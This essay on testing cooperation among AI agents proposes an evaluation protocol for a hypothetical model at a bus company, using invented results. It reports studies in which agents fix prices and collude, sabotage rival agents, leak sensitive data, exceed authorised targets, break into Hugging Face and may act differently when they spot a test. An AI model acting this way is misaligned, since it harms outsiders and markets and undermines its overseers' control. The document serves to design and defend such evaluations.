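The certification proposal and Tilli's differ on how much a whole scenario can prove. Tilli considers behaviour in a simulated dilemma a weak guide to anything else. The case for certification is that nobody can reliably read an agent's intentions, so simulations close to the real job are the only evidence left. Which view is more convincing depends on the evaluator. A regulator of online prices knows the market and can simulate it fairly closely. A developer releasing a general model doesn't know where people will use it, so it would learn more from testing properties that carry over between settings. A certificate doesn't show why an agent passed,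 so it is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in another market. Property tests, however, can miss failures that no property on the list describes.

### A protocol for one model

A company can combine these ideas with the experimental designs from earlier sections. Suppose a bus company uses AI agents to arrange repairs. One agent has the list of faulty buses, another has the budget and timetable, and the garages have their own agents. The company is considering a new model, called Alder here. To test it, the company writes 100 repair jobs, keeps them private, and counts a job as a success if the bus is back on the road on time and within budget. The results in the table are invented.

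| Part | Question | Result for Alder | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo control: one agent gets all the information | Can Alder do the work at all? | 92% of jobs succeed | Continues; below 80%, it would reject Alder |
| Self-pairing: two copies each get half the information | Does Alder lose much by having to exchange information? | 90% succeed | Lets copies of Alder work together |
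| Cross-play: Alder works with each of four models it has not met before | Can it work with unfamiliar partners? | 89%, 87%, 86% and 68% succeed | Has a person handle garages that use the fourth model |
| Scripted partner: a garage's reports are right five times, wrong twice, then right again | Does Alder respond to failures, and does it recover? | Checks 20% of reports before the failures, 70% just after and 35% later | Accepts Alder; if it had kept checking 20%, the company would impose its own checks |
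| Memoryless baseline: the same jobs without notes on earlier ones | Does Alder's trust come from the garage's record? | Checks 60% of reports throughout | Treats the drop to 20% as learned; a baseline of 20% would mean that Alder checks little with anyone |
| Changed incentives: each copy has its own score, and helping is either free or costly | Does Alder help when it gains nothing? | 88% succeed when helping is free, 55% when it is costly | Gives its agents a shared score |
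| Repeat after each update, with new jobs | Do the results still hold? | Success with costly help falls to 30% | Keeps the old version for jobs that involve favours |

In the last two jobs of each series with a scripted partner, a new garage replaces the original one, to separate trust in the original garage from familiarity with the work.

The solo control helps the company tell a model that can't plan repairs from one that can't cooperate. Changing the incentives tests whether a model that helps would still help if it didn't share the reward.

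Some of this testing can continue once the agents are at work. Chen recommends that buyers require well-calibrated trust, rather than as much checking as possible, and that operators log which agents check which others. The bus company could then notice if Alder stopped checking a garage that had begun to make mistakes.

### How many runs this takes

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the company needs to detect. If p and q are the success rates in two conditions, the number of runs needed in each is about

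7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 90% from 75% takes 97 runs per condition, so 100 jobs are enough, while distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680. The company doesn't need to know whether Alder's two-point drop from solo work to self-pairing is real, and 100 jobs are too few to tell.

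The drop to 68% with the fourth partner is so large that chance is very unlikely to explain it. But testing several partners makes false alarms more likely. If all four were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one looked significantly different at the 5% level would be 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The company should repeat the test with any partner whose result is borderline before acting on that result.

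With the scripted partner, each series of jobs counts as one observation, because what happens in one job affects the next. Thirty series per condition are enough to detect a difference of about 35 percentage points in how often Alder checks the next report. There are three conditions (a reliable garage, a failing garage and an Alder without memory) and 12 short jobs per series, which makes 1,080 jobs. The solo control and self-pairing need 100 jobs each, cross-play needs 400 and the changed incentives need 200. A test of harmful deals, described below, adds 100, for a total of 1,980.

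Writing 100 different jobs would be better than repeating a few many times. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on 70 scientific tasks, each run ten times. If the 700 runs had been independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would have been 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. The runs gave only about as much precision as 120 to 200 independent ones. Repeating a task added little because a given model tended to solve it nearly always or hardly ever.

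The computing is affordable for a company that will rely on the agents every day. In the same report, a coding task with Fable 5.1 at medium reasoning effort costs $3.53 on average. The protocol needs 2,680 agent runs, counting each live agent separately, which would cost about $9,500 at that price. Writing 100 realistic jobs, and replacing them after each update, would probably cost more. To save money, the company could start each retest with self-pairing and changed incentives, and run the rest only if one of those results had moved by at least 15 points.

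New jobs also make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. The company should vary when the scripted garage fails, or a model could learn to check the sixth and seventh reports. It should also make the jobs look like ordinary repairs, in case Alder behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Partners nobody has tested

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can test every pairing of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that a company that doesn't control the other agents can simulate them, though the simulations may not match the real ones, or arrange joint tests with their owners. In an open market, the possible partners are unlimited and keep changing, so old results become outdated. The report concludes that the less a company knows about the conditions its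 agent will face, the more it has to rely on what the agent can do rather than what it tends to do.

Adding partners helps more here than adding runs with the same ones. Suppose the company picks partners at random from all the agents Alder might meet, and Alder works well with every one. After four partners, the company can be 95% confident only that Alder would work badly with less than 53% of those agents (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). After 20 partners, the figure is 14%. Four partners are enough if the company deals with only four garages, but far too few for an open market.

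Evaluators can find some dangerous combinations of agents without running them. They first list every minimal set of capabilities that together would allow something forbidden. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that a group of agents is unsafe if, and only if, its members' combined capabilities include one of those sets. If one agent can read payroll records and another can send email to outsiders, each may be safe alone, while the two together could leak everyone's salary. A computer can check even large groups quickly. The check only covers what the agents could do, though, and it depends on the list being complete.

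### When cooperation should lose marks

Some of the models that cooperate best in these tests would be bad for everyone else, and a test that scored joint profit would reward them for colluding. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without any direct channel still colluded, using a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

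*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports five runs of a contest in which agents operate competing vending-machine businesses. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it went ahead after describing its own plan as "technically collusion". Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Five runs are few, but they show why the choice of partners matters. In those runs, Opus 4.8 joined a cartel only when another agent suggested it, so it would have looked honest with partners that never suggested one.

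Sharing information can also be harmful. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that teams of agents broke substantially more safety rules than single agents. When agents broke rules in their messages to one another, they mostly leaked sensitive information rather than writing to the wrong recipient. A test that rewards every answered request would reward these leaks.

The bus company can test for such behaviour with a scripted garage that offers an earlier slot if Alder tells the insurer the damage is worse than it is. Suppose the deal is worth $100 to the bus company and $200 to the garage, and costs the insurer $400. The bus company and the garage gain $300 together, but the three parties lose $100 overall. Reporting results separately for the user, the partner and outsiders shows this harm, which a single cooperation score could hide. If Alder refuses all 100 offers, the company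 can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 3% of offers like these.

An agent should also lose marks for letting others exploit it. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent that always cooperates gets nothing from ten rounds against a partner that always defects, and the partner gets 30. Tit for Tat cooperates with that partner only in the first round, so it gets 9 and the partner gets 12. The company should include a garage that asks for favours and never returns them, and give Alder credit when it stops helping that garage.

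### Will better models close the gap unaided?

Much of this testing will soon be unnecessary if stronger models learn to work together anyway, and there is good evidence that they do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the stronger Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

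In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. Agents of every model began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. OpenAI reports a similar improvement in staying within limits. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

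The stronger Claude models often locked the other agents out before making peace. On a large software project, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by rarely touching one another's files. Only the newer Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Fable 5, the only model that proposed price-fixing, was more advanced than Opus 4.8.

It's also unclear how much of the progress happened without deliberate effort by developers. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company was clearly working on the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers do not currently train language agents for strategic dealings with competing agents, although research on other AI systems shows that training can make cooperation more reliable.

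Models will probably get better at working together as their general ability improves, but there is much less reason to expect them to become more willing to keep a promise against their own interest or refuse to join a profitable cartel. The bus company could repeat the protocol to find out which parts of it are no longer needed. If pairs of Alder agents do as well as one agent through several updates, the company can drop the self-pairing test, but it should keep the test with offers to cheat the insurer.

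### What developers and governments test now

Developers have begun to test teams, but mostly for speed and quality of work. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic compares one Fable 5.1 agent with a team of five and with a lead agent that can start helpers, on 166 tasks that involve rebuilding a program. The team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the single agent's time, but at a higher cost. The comparison resembles the protocol's solo control and self-pairing. However, every team member saw the full task, so none depended on another for essential information, and no other developer's model took part. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 5 also lists the coordination of several agents among the capabilities it tested.

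The experiments with lying scouts and rival programmers come much closer to testing trust and cooperation, but Anthropic published them as separate research. OpenAI's new test measures whether a model stays within its authorised task, which would matter in a team but isn't a test of cooperation. Andon Labs' contest brings together models from different developers and is the closest of these to cross-play.

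Official bodies have done more to describe the need for better evaluations than to meet it. The Singapore Consensus makes trustworthy interaction between agents a research priority, and Reid and colleagues offer a framework for companies rather than test results for particular models. The joint exercises they suggest would fill the clearest gap in developers' own testing by letting companies test their agents with one another's in a closed environment before the agents interact in a real market.
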